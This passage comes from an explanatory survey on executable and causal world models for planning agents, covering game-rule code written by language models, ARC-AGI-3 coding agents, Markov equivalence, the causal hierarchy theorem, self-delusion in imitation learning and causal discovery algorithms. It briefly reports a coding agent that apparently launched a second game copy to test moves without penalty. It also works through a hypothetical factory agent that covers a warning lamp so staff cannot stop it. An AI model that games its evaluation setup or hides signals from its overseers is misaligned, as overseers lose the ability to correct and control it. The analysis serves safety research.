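3. The system turns every recorded move into tests. They check whether the program runs without crashing and reproduces the recorded state, observations, rewards and legal moves.
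4. When a test fails, the system sends the error report back to the language model, which writes a new version. The system keeps a tree of versions and chooses which to repair next, favoring those that pass many tests or have had few repairs. This continues until one passes everything or the budget runs out.
5. During play, a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses the program to simulate 1,000 continuations before each move and picks the most promising one.

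This produced correct programs for the five games without hidden information. The resulting player beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves, in all five games, and it did about as well as a player that searched with the true rules. The full set had ten games, including four that the researchers had invented, and the player beat or matched Gemini in nine of them.

The exception was an invented card game called Hand of War, but the worst program was for gin rummy, whose scoring has many stages. It still failed about a fifth of its tests after 500 calls to the language model. The player beat Gemini at gin rummy anyway because Gemini played so badly, which means that winning is weak evidence that a model's rules are right.

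Hidden information also makes it harder to know what the variables stand for. In most of these experiments, the recorded games included the hidden cards. When Lehrach and colleagues withheld those cards, the tests could check a program only against what players had seen. A program could then pass even if a variable named after the opponent's hand held something else, and a designer who edited that variable would change the wrong thing. The written rules make this less likely, since the language model follows them when it designs the program.

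WorldCoder writes one program for the whole environment. *PoE-World* (2025) has a language model write many small programs, each covering one regularity, and multiplies their predictions together using weights fitted to data. The researchers tested it on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, after giving it a short demonstration of each. In Montezuma's Revenge the player must collect a key to score, and the demonstration didn't show this. PoE-World with a planner was the only method they tried that got the key, both in the original game and in a version with the objects rearranged. Its success in the rearranged version suggests that the small programs had captured how individual objects behave. But the programs were far from complete. In one prediction test, where a perfect score is 1, PoE-World scored 0.31 and WorldCoder scored 0.10.

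### Coding agents that keep their own model

By 2026 language models could write and revise such programs in the middle of a game, without being told the rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract puzzle games in which the player must work out both the rules and the goal. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reports that leading AI systems scored below 1% on it in March 2026. Rodionov then gave a coding agent templates for a Python world model and told it to replay all past observations whenever it changed the model, simplify the code regularly, and test its plans in the model before acting. A helper program carried out each plan one action at a time and stopped as soon as the real screen differed from the predicted one. Using GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58%, on a scale that compares its number of actions with a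 human's.

The replay test checks symbol grounding as well as the rules. The agent's code has to translate the first screen into a model state and then draw every later screen from the model, matching all 64 × 64 cells. A variable linked to the wrong object will usually produce a wrong picture.

A follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), tested which of these instructions had helped. One version of the agent kept only a written description of the game. Requiring a runnable model as well, without the replay test, lowered the score in three of four settings. The version with code, simplification and replay tests scored highest in all four, though sometimes narrowly. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, that version completed every public level. At the highest effort setting, the version with only a written description also completed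 every public level, using 41% fewer actions than people did. These games were already public when that model came out, so they may have been in its training data.

Strong models can play well without an explicit program, so a designer who wants one for safety has to justify it by the ability to inspect and edit it. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) argues that people can inspect, replay and verify such code separately from the language model that wrote it.

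Editing the code changes the agent's behavior only if the agent plans with that code. In Lehrach and colleagues' design, the search procedure uses the program to choose every move, so edits do change behavior. Rodionov's coding agent chooses its own actions and can bypass the helper program that tests its plans. If someone deleted the stop button from the Python file, the language model would still have information about the button and could use it when choosing actions. The agent might also find other ways to predict outcomes. In an early version of the setup, an agent appears to have started a second copy of the game to try out moves without losing points, which Rodionov has since blocked. For counterfactual planning, the builders would have to ensure that only a search in the edited program selects actions.

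### Code that fits every recorded game and is still wrong

A program can run without errors and still have the wrong rules. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), which trains small language models to write game programs, notes that a planner can use any program with correct syntax, but that strong play also depends on correct rules. Passing every test drawn from recorded games does not guarantee that the rules are correct. For a game called Bargaining, Lehrach and colleagues' programs passed all such tests but got about 2% of new moves wrong. Without access to hidden information, the functions that guess the hidden state were 100% accurate on the recorded games but 67% accurate on new ones.

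In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) studied how this happens, using a small chess-like game with one additional rule. If a game reaches 100 moves with both generals still on the board, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decides only 2.5% of games when players move at random. However, 43% of games between competent planners reached the limit, compared with 3% of random games.

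Suppose the test uses N random games, and the rule decides each one with probability r. The probability that none of the games shows the rule is

(1 − r)^N.

With r = 0.025 and N = 40, the probability that the rule never comes up in the recorded games is about 36%. In that case, a program that lacks the rule fits every recorded game, and no method of learning from that record could discover the mistake. With 200 games the probability falls to 0.6%, but it would be higher for a rarer rule.

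To measure the effect of leaving out the rule, Aguilar Martín had a planner use the incomplete version of the game against an opponent that had the correct rules. The planner scored 40.4%, counting a draw as half a win, while one with the correct rules scored 49.5%. The incomplete version was correct in more than 98% of the situations its planner visited, but its errors came at the move limit, where the game was decided.

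Programs written by a language model did even worse. Aguilar Martín left the rule out of the written instructions and had GPT-5.4 mini produce 20 programs. Nine passed the test on recorded games, all in cases where the recorded games didn't show the rule, and scored 34.5%. When the instructions included the rule, all 20 programs passed and scored 47.1%.

The language model's program still lacked the rule after 54 real examples of it and 12 rounds of correction, but stating the rule in words worked at the first attempt. Aguilar Martín concludes that these models translate rules into code and do not infer them from examples. That is probably too broad, since most of these repair attempts were single runs on one game. Rodionov's agent solved eight ARC-AGI-3 games with GPT-5.4, a model from the same family, without being told the rules. Unlike the language model in Aguilar Martín's loop, it could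 choose its own experiments.

In very small worlds, a complete check is possible. Aguilar Martín compared a generated tic-tac-toe program with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect a planner. In larger worlds, it helps to test the model in the situations that the planner will consider. In a small game with hidden information, a deliberately faulty function passed all 8,156 checks drawn from 2,000 random games, but the planner that used it lost every match. Replacing one of the random games with one played by a competent planner exposed the fault.

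Aguilar Martín also proves that the expected score a planner loses through errors in its model cannot exceed the probability that its search ever uses the model where the model is wrong. This limit is reassuring when the planner stays close to the situations in the record, but counterfactual planning deliberately takes it elsewhere, as it does after someone presses the stop button. The limit also assumes that the worst outcome is losing one game, and an accident in a factory could be far worse.

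Reading the code can reveal errors that don't show up in recorded games. Aguilar Martín judged whether a program had learned the additional rule by looking for it in the code, which works no matter how rarely the rule applies. Designers of a stop button can find the lines that describe what happens after a press and confirm that those lines don't include an explosion. However, they cannot look for an effect that nobody has thought of, such as the new machine blocking the corridor.

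## Can a Bayesian network learned only to predict be used for planning?

A Bayesian network learned from data can mispredict what happens when an agent acts, even if the data cover every situation and the network gives the correct probability for everything an observer could see, including rare events. This differs from a game program with a missing rule, which goes wrong in situations absent from the recorded games. A planner can rely on the network only if its designers know something that a good fit to the data does not establish, such as which way the arrows should point or why people took the recorded actions.

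### A lamp that seems to stop the machine

Suppose a machine in the paperclip factory halts on 20% of days. A camera points at a warning lamp, which is lit on 90% of days with a halt and 5% of days without one. A typical record of 1,000 days looks like this.

| | Lamp lit | Lamp dark |
|---|---|---|
| Machine halted | 180 | 20 |
| Machine running | 40 | 760 |

A network with an arrow from the halt to the lamp stores P(halt) = 0.2, P(lit | halt) = 0.9 and P(lit | no halt) = 0.05. A network with the arrow reversed stores P(lit) = 0.22, P(halt | lit) = 180/220 (about 0.82) and P(halt | dark) = 20/780 (about 0.026). Both networks reproduce all four cells. For example, the top left cell is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 in the first network and 0.22 × 180/220 = 0.18 in the second. Since the two networks give every possible record the same probability, watching the factory for longer would never provide evidence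 for one over the other.

Now suppose the agent can cover the lamp so that it looks dark. If the arrow runs from the halt to the lamp, covering the lamp cuts that arrow, and P(halt | do(dark)) is still 0.2. In the reversed network, no arrow enters the lamp, so covering it cuts nothing, and the predicted probability of a halt falls to 0.026.

Suppose a running machine makes 100 paperclips a day and covering the lamp uses up 10. The reversed network predicts a net output of about 87 paperclips if the agent covers the lamp and 80 if it doesn't, so the agent covers it. If halts actually cause the lamp to light, the agent nets only 70 and the staff lose their warning. If a halt means that people have stopped the agent, then it has covered a warning lamp to avoid being stopped.

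A hidden common cause would fit the same record. For example, a power fault might occur on 20% of days, always halt the machine, and light the lamp 90% of the time. The network would then have no arrow between the halt and the lamp. All three structures predict the same observations but different results when someone intervenes.

| Structure | P(halt) after seeing a dark lamp | P(halt) after covering the lamp | P(lit) after halting the machine by hand |
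|---|---|---|---|
| Halt → lamp | 0.026 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Lamp → halt | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.22 |
| Fault → both | 0.026 | 0.2 | 0.22 |

Two short experiments would answer the question. Covering the lamp on randomly chosen days would test whether the lamp causes halts, and halting the machine by hand would test whether halts light the lamp.

### Which graphs fit the same data

The two networks without a hidden fault are Markov equivalent. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, call two graphs equivalent if, whatever numbers we put in the tables of one, we can find numbers for the other that give the same joint distribution. They proved that this happens exactly when the graphs satisfy two conditions:

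- They link the same pairs of variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows.
- They have the same "head-to-head" meetings, where arrows from two variables that have no link between them point into a third.

The chains a → b → c and a ← b ← c and the fork a ← b → c are all equivalent. All three imply that a and c are independent once we know b. The graph a → b ← c is different, because it implies that a and c are independent until we learn b.

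The full dice game has this head-to-head pattern, since arrows from the green die and the red die meet at the score. If we reversed either arrow, the graph would imply that the dice are independent once we know the score. This is false in the recorded games, because when the score is 7 we can work out exactly what the red die shows from the green die. Algorithms that recover arrows from data use such patterns. A network with only a halt and a lamp can't contain one, because the pattern needs three variables.

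Covering the lamp distinguishes the two networks, although Verma and Pearl describe equivalent models as experimentally indistinguishable. Their formal definition compares joint distributions, so the description is true only if an experiment means collecting more observations.

An agent that knows only the equivalence class can plan without assuming that one particular graph is correct. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds the sets of variables worth intervening on in at least one of the possible graphs. In the lamp example, leaving the lamp alone is best under one graph and covering it is best under the other, so the agent can't rule out either option in advance and has to try both. That is reasonable for a lamp, but not when one of the actions could destroy the factory.

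### The causal hierarchy theorem

The lamp example is typical. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim et al., 2022) proves the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. The theorem covers all structural causal models that have a given set of observable variables and no causal loops. A higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that agrees with the true model on all questions at the lower level also agrees with it on all questions at the higher level. The theorem states that the models for which any collapse occurs have measure zero, so if we drew the true model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of a collapse would be 0.

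The result is even stronger for the step from seeing to doing, the one that matters to a planner, because that collapse never occurs. For every model, another model implies exactly the same observations but different effects of some intervention. Where the variables depend on each other, the proof builds the second model by making all of them depend on a single hidden cause, like the power fault in the factory.

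A hidden common cause can also mask a real effect, making the variables look unrelated. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated. This could happen if the treatment did nothing, but it could also happen if the treatment worked. Suppose each patient's case depends on two hidden coin flips, and doctors give the treatment only when the coins match. Patients whose first coin is heads always recover. The treatment would also cure patients who flipped tails, then heads, but they never get it because their coins don't match. Treating everyone would therefore raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4.

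The theorem assumes the learner already knows the full observational distribution, so more observational data or a more powerful learner would not help. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) applies the result to causal models built from neural networks. For almost any true model, one of these networks can match all the observational data and still make wrong predictions about interventions.

The theorem does not rule out causal inference. It shows only that data without causal assumptions cannot answer some questions about interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues write that it is not a general impossibility result, and that much of their field studies which assumptions are enough. For example, an engineer who knows that the wiring runs from the machine to the lamp can use the record of 1,000 days to predict the effect of covering the lamp.

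### What the arrows assume

The arrows in a learned graph do not show that this kind of assumption holds. *Beware of the DAG!* (Dawid, 2010) criticizes attempts to draw causal conclusions from independences in observational data. (A DAG is a directed acyclic graph, the kind that Bayesian networks use.) Dawid argues that this practice needs more explicit justification than it usually gets, and that researchers should keep the formal language of causation separate from their intuitive causal assumptions. Anyone who uses an arrow to predict the effect of an intervention therefore has to justify doing so.

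Adding the intervention to the graph is one way to make that claim explicit. Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, surveys several ways of reading causal graphs and prefers graphs with an extra node for each possible intervention. In the factory, the new node would have the settings "leave alone" and "cover", with an arrow into the lamp. The graph with halt → lamp then implies that halts are equally common under both settings. The graph with lamp → halt implies that halts are rare whenever the lamp is dark, whether someone covered it or it went dark by itself. The enlarged graphs are no longer Markov equivalent, because the arrows from the new node and the halt meet at the lamp only in the first graph. Records from days when someone covered the lamp could refute either graph.

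Pearl and Dawid disagree less about this than the title of Dawid's earlier paper suggests. In *Causation and decision*, Pearl (2022) finds a later framework of Dawid's compatible in many respects with ordinary causal graphs. Using a different formal language also doesn't remove the need for assumptions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) compare three such languages in *Causal Inference* and write that predicting the consequences of interventions takes assumptions beyond those of a purely associational analysis.

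### Records of other people's decisions

A planning agent's training data usually include real interventions, but these may not solve the problem, because people choose actions for reasons that may be missing from the data.

In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps these patients and harms everyone else. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have. In the recorded data, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if everyone took the drug, only 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The doctors' own choices give a survival rate of 44%, calculated from the example's probabilities. An agent that did not see blood pressure and mistook the recorded survival rates for the drug's effects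 would treat everyone and cut survival from 44% to 25%.

Resistance is a confounder here because it affects both the action and the outcome. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) states that a model trained on driving logs can treat a proposed action as an intervention only if the logged action carries no information about the world beyond what is in the history given to the model.

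*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) illustrates a similar condition with boats. The condition holds for an autopilot that steers from the same camera as the model, with some random variation, but not for a skipper who feels the current and steers against it. Suppose a current pushes the boat one meter to the right half the time, and the skipper always corrects for it exactly. In the log, the boat then goes straight whether or not the skipper turns the wheel. A model trained only on the camera images and wheel positions will learn that the wheel has no effect. Its forecasts match the whole log, but a planner that relied on them would have no reason to steer around a rock.

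Designers cannot confirm from the recorded data alone that the skipper had no such extra information. They have to know this from how the data was produced, or have the agent choose some actions at random.

The same difficulty affects agents built from several language models. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) analyzes systems in which each module's output feeds others. A hidden factor can influence both a module's choice of action and what happens afterward, so a model that predicts observations accurately may still learn the action's effects incorrectly. The paper proves that this error can spread between modules along several paths at once.

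Interventional data may also fail to help if the learner doesn't use them. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) tested language models on artificial worlds in which two variables were negatively correlated although one raised the other. The researchers varied the share of interventional data in training across six levels, from none to all. The models' accuracy on the sign of the effect was 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Even the models trained only on interventions did poorly, so a lack of causal information cannot be the whole explanation. The result comes from one family of small, controlled worlds, so it is weak evidence about a large agent that can run its own experiments.

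### Taking one's own action as evidence

A model can describe the recorded decisions perfectly and still mislead an agent that uses it to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one. A sequence model, which predicts each event from the events before it, learns from many such games without being given the prize's location.

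The model predicts well when the expert plays. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert has picked box 1, it correctly predicts a prize. When the model plays, it picks a box at random, since both are equally likely, and then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it. It therefore assigns probability 1 to finding the prize in whichever box it chose, although the real probability is still 1/2.

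Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. With θ for the prize's location and a for the chosen box, the model computes P(θ | a) when it should compute P(θ | do(a)), which equals P(θ). They distinguish the problem from confounding in recorded data. The model's description of the expert is right, and the error comes from applying it to an action the expert didn't choose. Correcting the error requires knowing the causal order, because the model's certainty would be justified if opening a box determined where the prize was.

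In a longer game, the error can persist despite evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picked the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator pulls arm 3 at random and wins nothing. Its belief that arm 3 is best should fall from 20% to about 8%. If it also treats its own pull as the expert's choice, the belief rises to 33%. In two of the three runs they print for this kind of imitator, it settled mainly on a wrong arm. The imitator moved toward the best arm in all three runs where it treated its past pulls as interventions.

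A version of this problem affects language models, because their input includes their own output as well as the user's words. Ortega and colleagues imagine a conversation in which a fast-food chatbot invents a menu item, a customer corrects it twice, and the chatbot keeps returning to the item as if its own mention of it were evidence about the menu. They expect little harm when the rest of the text makes the hidden facts clear, and more when it is ambiguous. They also warn that a model trained on its own published text will confirm its own errors.

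One remedy during training is to let the learner choose an action, ask the expert what they would have done at that point, and train the learner on that answer. This keeps the learner from treating its own choice as evidence. The expert must be available to answer new questions during training, so a fixed set of recordings is not enough.

A planner of Holtman's kind avoids the simplest form of self-delusion because its predictor L takes the action as an input, not as an event to be explained. Ortega and colleagues point out that control engineering and reinforcement learning get the right result for the same reason. The error could return in an agent that sees only part of the world, because such an agent must estimate the current state from its history. An estimator trained on an expert's games might infer hidden facts from the agent's own past actions.

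### A predictor that ignores the action

Giving L an input for the action does not ensure that the learned function uses it. Holtman describes a predictor L⁻ that scores well on the record but never looks at the proposed action, and gives two ways in which a learner could arrive at one. L⁻ could be a huge lookup table, with the next state for every state in the record. Or it could contain a model of the agent's own computer, work out what the agent would normally do, and predict the result of that:

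L⁻(s', s, a) = S(s', s, π(s)).

Here π is the policy the agent followed while it collected the data. The right side does not contain the proposed action a. If every recorded action came from π, then a = π(s) throughout the data, and L⁻ fits the data exactly as well as the true transition function S does.

Such predictors are also a practical concern. *AnyGoal* (2026) notes that a world model trained on one policy's behavior can become one wherever the policy tried few different actions. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) finds that models that learn to predict a compressed summary of the future can develop the same fault for another reason. During training, the target summary already contains the effect of the action, so a predictor can learn to match it without using the action input.

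*Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) reports partial versions of the fault. The researchers copied a simulator mid-run, gave the copy a different action, and compared the true change in outcome with the change that the model predicted. In the fifth of cases where the actions differed most, the typical true change was about 17 times as large as the predicted one in one trained model and about 6 times as large in another. Neither model ignored the action completely, but a planner using either one would have greatly underestimated the differences between its options.

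Holtman's criterion L ≈ S rules out L⁻ because the criterion also covers actions that the agent did not take. The record alone cannot enforce this criterion, so Holtman also relies on a preference for shorter functions and on random exploration. When two functions fit equally well, the learning system prefers the shorter one, which counts against a giant lookup table. Random exploration adds cases where the agent did something other than π(s).

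The agent may have to explore often, or the learner may have to give exploratory steps extra weight. If the agent has two actions and chooses at random on 1% of its steps, half of those choices will match its policy anyway, so only 0.5% of the record can reveal L⁻'s errors. If nothing else in the world is random, L⁻ could still be right on the other 99.5%, and a learner that accepts a small error rate might keep it.

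A separate off-policy test reveals much more. Engineers choose a state s and an action a that the agent would not take there, put the system in s, carry out a, and compare the actual next state with the prediction. Because every case uses an action the agent would not take, L⁻ will probably fail most of the cases where the action affects the next state. To test predictions about a stop button, for example, the engineers could press the button on a test machine and then make the machine keep working, which the deployed agent would never do.

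### Five dollars or ten

Holtman regards this way of testing a predictor as the standard answer in statistics and engineering to the five-and-ten problem. In this problem, an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The puzzle is how an agent that knows its own program could end up taking the $5.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, presents an agent that decides by searching for mathematical proofs. The agent is programmed to take the $5 if it finds a proof of the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

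1. Suppose that the agent finds such a proof. It takes the $5.
2. The first half of the statement is then true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent did not take the $10.
3. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true, and the agent can prove this much about itself.
4. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "a proof of this statement would make it true", then the system can prove the statement.
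5. If the agent searches for long enough, it therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent never tests its belief that the $10 is worthless, because that belief keeps it from taking the $10. Thinking for longer does not correct the belief. An agent that reasons with probabilities has a related difficulty. If it is certain it will take the $5, the probability of any result given that it takes the $10 is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

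Holtman thinks an engineer can avoid this problem by treating the agent's belief as a theory about S and trying to refute it. To test it, the engineer makes the agent take the $10 and sees what it gets. Holtman reports that most people in AI, robotics and statistics can easily build an agent that avoids the problem, and he is puzzled that some researchers on embedded agency still consider it a major open question.

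*Embedded Agency* accepts that random exploration often works, provided that the agent cannot predict when it will explore. Being unsure of its own action is not enough, because an agent might believe that it would go right instead of left only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so expect going right to end badly.

The paper's main objection to exploration is that an action can have different results as a rare accident than as the agent's regular choice. Its example is an agent that applies for a job as a security guard and lets the interviewer read its program. The agent might get away with one theft caused by an unforeseeable random choice, but if its program made stealing the normal choice, the interviewer would notice and not hire it. Experience from random thefts would therefore mislead the agent about the results of stealing regularly.

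The survey also argues that the problem looks easy to an engineer because the engineer sees the agent from outside and has already divided the world into the agent and everything else. It describes this division as most of the work, and an agent inside the world cannot observe it. The survey gives as its reason for studying the puzzle that nobody has a satisfactory theory of what it means to consider an action one will not take, even when the only question is which pile of money is larger. It does not cite a worry that intelligent machines will have trouble working out their own actions.

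For the agents that Holtman specifies, the engineering answer seems sufficient. Their designers fix in advance where actions enter the model, the search tries each action without first predicting which one it will choose, and engineers can test L on actions that the agent would not take. This answer does not cover the security guard example, because the interviewer responds to the program itself, while in Holtman's standard diagrams the policy affects the environment only through the agent's actions. Human overseers who read an agent's program before they switch it on are in the same position as the interviewer, and testing one action at a time would not capture how they respond.

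## How is causal structure learned, and what does it take?

Data on halts and lit lamps alone cannot show which way the arrow between them points, but data on more variables sometimes can. Suppose the paperclip factory's data also include jams and wire shortages. Either can halt the machine, neither makes the other more likely, and a halt usually lights the lamp. The true graph then has arrows from the jam and the wire shortage to the halt, and from the halt to the lamp. Causal discovery algorithms try to recover such a graph from data.

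### Removing links by testing

PC, one of the oldest of these algorithms, tests which variables are independent. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) demonstrates PC on a graph of this shape. It works as follows with the factory's variables.

1. Link every pair of variables, without arrowheads. Four variables give six links.
2. Remove the link between any two variables that are independent. Jams are as common on days with a wire shortage as on other days, so that link goes.
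3. Remove the link between two variables that become independent once a third is known. Jams and lit lamps tend to fall on the same days. But among days with a halt, the lamp lights on 90% whether or not the machine jammed, so the link between jam and lamp goes. The link between wire shortage and lamp goes for the same reason. (In larger graphs, the algorithm then repeats this step with two known variables, then three, and so on.)
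4. Look for head-to-head meetings. The jam and the wire shortage both link to the halt but not to each other, and they were independent before anyone took the halt into account. Both arrows must therefore point into the halt.
5. Direct the remaining links where possible. If the lamp caused the halt, the jam and the lamp would also meet head to head there, and they would have been independent in step 2. They were not, so the arrow runs from the halt to the lamp.

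PC takes a table of observations and a statistical test of independence. It outputs a Markov equivalence class, drawn as a graph in which a link has no arrowhead if its direction differs among the equivalent graphs. In this example, every link has an arrowhead. PC can handle tens of thousands of variables if each has few links.

PC can go badly wrong if a hidden variable causes two of the recorded ones. Suppose an unrecorded electrical fault halts the machine and lights the lamp, and halts themselves have no effect on the lamp. Jams are then independent of the lamp. PC detects this independence in step 2, so it draws arrows into the halt from both the jam and the lamp. A planner with this graph would cover the lamp to keep the machine running.

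A related algorithm, FCI (fast causal inference), allows for hidden causes. On the same record, it would put a circle at the lamp's end of the link, meaning that the lamp may cause halts, or something hidden may cause both. FCI can sometimes rule out a hidden cause. When halts light the lamp, jams and the lamp are independent given a halt. They would not be independent if the halt and the lamp also shared a hidden cause.

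PC also assumes faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data reflects the graph and none comes from effects that cancel out. A skipper who steers exactly against the current breaks this assumption. The boat goes straight whichever way the wheel turns, so PC would remove the link between the wheel and the boat's path, even if the data included the current. People build thermostats, autopilots and safety systems to produce exact cancellation, though it may be rare in nature.

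Finally, the tests need enough data. If the record contains few jams, a test may miss their connection with the lamp, and PC may again draw the arrow from the lamp to the halt. Glymour and colleagues point out that the guarantee for such methods assumes unlimited data. In general, it gives no error probability for a record of a given size.

### Scoring whole graphs

Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) scores each candidate graph, typically by how well it fits the data minus a penalty for each extra parameter. It starts with no arrows and keeps adding whichever one improves the score most. When no addition helps, it removes arrows in the same way. GES takes the same input as PC, returns the same kind of output, and makes nearly the same assumptions. With unlimited data, the two reach the same equivalence class.

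With limited data, GES tends to add too many links. In *Less Greedy Equivalence Search*, Ejaz and Bareinboim (2025) simulated 100 data sets of 1,000 samples each from one four-variable graph. At an early step of the search, a link absent from the true graph scored higher than a correct one in 31% of the data sets. Their variant avoids linking a pair of variables once any score suggests they are independent. It ran up to ten times faster than GES and made as few as half as many structural errors.

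The variant can also start from a hand-drawn graph, and with unlimited data it reaches the right equivalence class from any starting point. This suits designers who have a rough graph from experts, but the data cannot correct an arrow the experts drew backwards if the graphs with either direction belong to the same class.

Searching through graphs is slow because there are so many of them. Three variables already allow 25 graphs without loops, and the number grows faster than exponentially. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, replaced the search with a continuous optimization problem. Their method, NOTEARS, takes a table X with n rows of observations and d columns of variables. In its basic form it assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise. The output is a table of weights W, in which a nonzero entry means an arrow. NOTEARS minimizes

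(1/2n) ‖X − XW‖² + λ‖W‖₁, subject to h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0.

The first term is the squared error from predicting every variable from its parents, and the second penalizes large weights so that weak arrows disappear. The function h measures loops by squaring each weight (W∘W) and adding up the strength of every route that returns to its starting point. For two variables with weight a on the arrow from A to B and weight b on the arrow back, h = 2cosh(ab) − 2, which is 0 only when at least one arrow is missing.

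Because h is smooth, standard numerical methods can solve the problem, and the whole program takes about 50 lines of Python. But these methods are guaranteed only to find a solution that small changes do not improve, and Ejaz and Bareinboim note that NOTEARS lacks the large-sample guarantee of GES. NOTEARS also gives every arrow a direction, even where the equivalence class leaves the direction open, so those directions have to come from something other than independence.

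### Benchmarks that leak the answer

In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found that the directions largely came from the scale of the data. Suppose A has variance 1, and B is A plus independent noise of variance 1, so B has variance 2. The graph A → B leaves a squared error of 1 for A, which has no parent, and 1 for B, a total of 2. The reversed graph leaves 2 for B and 0.5 for A, a total of 2.5, so least squares picks the correct arrow.

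Now suppose someone records A in millimeters instead of centimeters. Its variance becomes 100, and the correct graph leaves an error of 101 while the reversed graph leaves 52, so the change of units flips the arrow.

This matters for benchmarks because researchers usually test these methods on simulated data. Each simulated variable typically inherits variation from its causes and adds some of its own, so variance tends to rise along the arrows. Reisach and colleagues measured how often a directed path led from a lower variance to a higher one. The average was above 0.94 in simulations, where 0.5 would be chance, but the figure was only 0.57 on a real data set of protein measurements. On the simulated data, a crude method that sorted the variables by variance, then predicted each one from those before it, did about as well as NOTEARS. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance,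 NOTEARS did far worse.

Even after rescaling, a simulated benchmark can be unreliable, because the correlation between neighbors in simulated chains tends to strengthen along the arrows, and rescaling does not remove this pattern. The arrows that PC and GES learn should not depend on units, because PC uses independence tests and GES uses scores that are the same for equivalent graphs. If a method does depend on units, designers can change the units of a few sensors and see whether the learned arrows flip.

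### How many experiments identify a graph

Randomizing a variable removes the arrows into it, so anything that still varies with it must be one of its effects. Removing those arrows also makes it impossible to detect the variable's causes, so covering the lamp at random cannot show whether halts cause it to light.

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, work out how many experiments a graph can require. They assume faithfulness, no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and enough data to know every independence exactly. An "experiment" is a whole randomized trial or a period of passive observation. With one randomized variable at a time, N variables (for N above 2) take N − 1 experiments in the worst case. If the experimenter can randomize any number of variables at once, independently of each other, the figure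 falls to

log₂(N) + 1,

with the logarithm rounded down. For 1,000 variables, that is 10 experiments instead of 999.

For example, eight variables can be numbered in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomizes every variable whose first digit is 1, the second does the same for the second digit, and the third for the third digit. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomizes one of them and not the other. That experiment shows whether the randomized variable directly affects the other. If it doesn't, either the arrow runs the other way or there is no arrow between them, and a fourth period without any intervention shows which is true.

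Experimenters can seldom set half of all variables at once. With 16 variables, they need seven experiments in the worst case if they can randomize at most four variables at a time, five if there is no limit, and 15 if they can randomize only one at a time. Fewer may be enough if they already know some of the graph or if some arrows are missing, since the worst case is a graph that links every pair.

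More experiments are needed when variables may have hidden common causes. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that N single-variable experiments are then always enough, or 2log₂(N) experiments that each randomize many variables. The example of the lamp and the halt fits this conjecture. Without a hidden common cause, the 1,000-day record and one experiment are enough to determine the direction of causation. If an electrical fault might cause both, the staff also have to halt the machine by hand as a second experiment.

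These numbers don't reflect how difficult the experiments are to run. A factory can cover a lamp at random, but it has to experiment with a dangerous machine's stop button in a simulator or on a test machine, and someone then has to argue that the results apply to the real machine.

Discovery algorithms can combine experimental data with passive records. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (2011) extends GES to do this. Ejaz and Bareinboim point out that the extended algorithm can be wrong even with unlimited data, and they offer one that is correct in that case and can handle more than a hundred variables.

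### Time order and random actions

If an agent records the state at every step, the record shows which events came first. If its model has arrows only from variables at one step to variables at the next, the direction of every link is known and no loop can form, so the learner doesn't need a constraint to rule out loops, as NOTEARS does. This works only if the steps are short enough to separate causes from their effects. If a halt lights the lamp within a single step, the two appear together, and the record again doesn't show which caused the other.

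The agent can also randomize its actions, so that no hidden factor influences both the action and its outcome. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) also requires every action to have some chance of occurring in the states that matter. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) concludes that under such conditions, an ordinary predictor can learn the right effects without any causal methods, given enough data.

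*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* simulates a hidden cause of both action and outcome. As the hidden cause grew stronger, the squared error of a model trained on passively collected data rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal structure stayed at 0.040.

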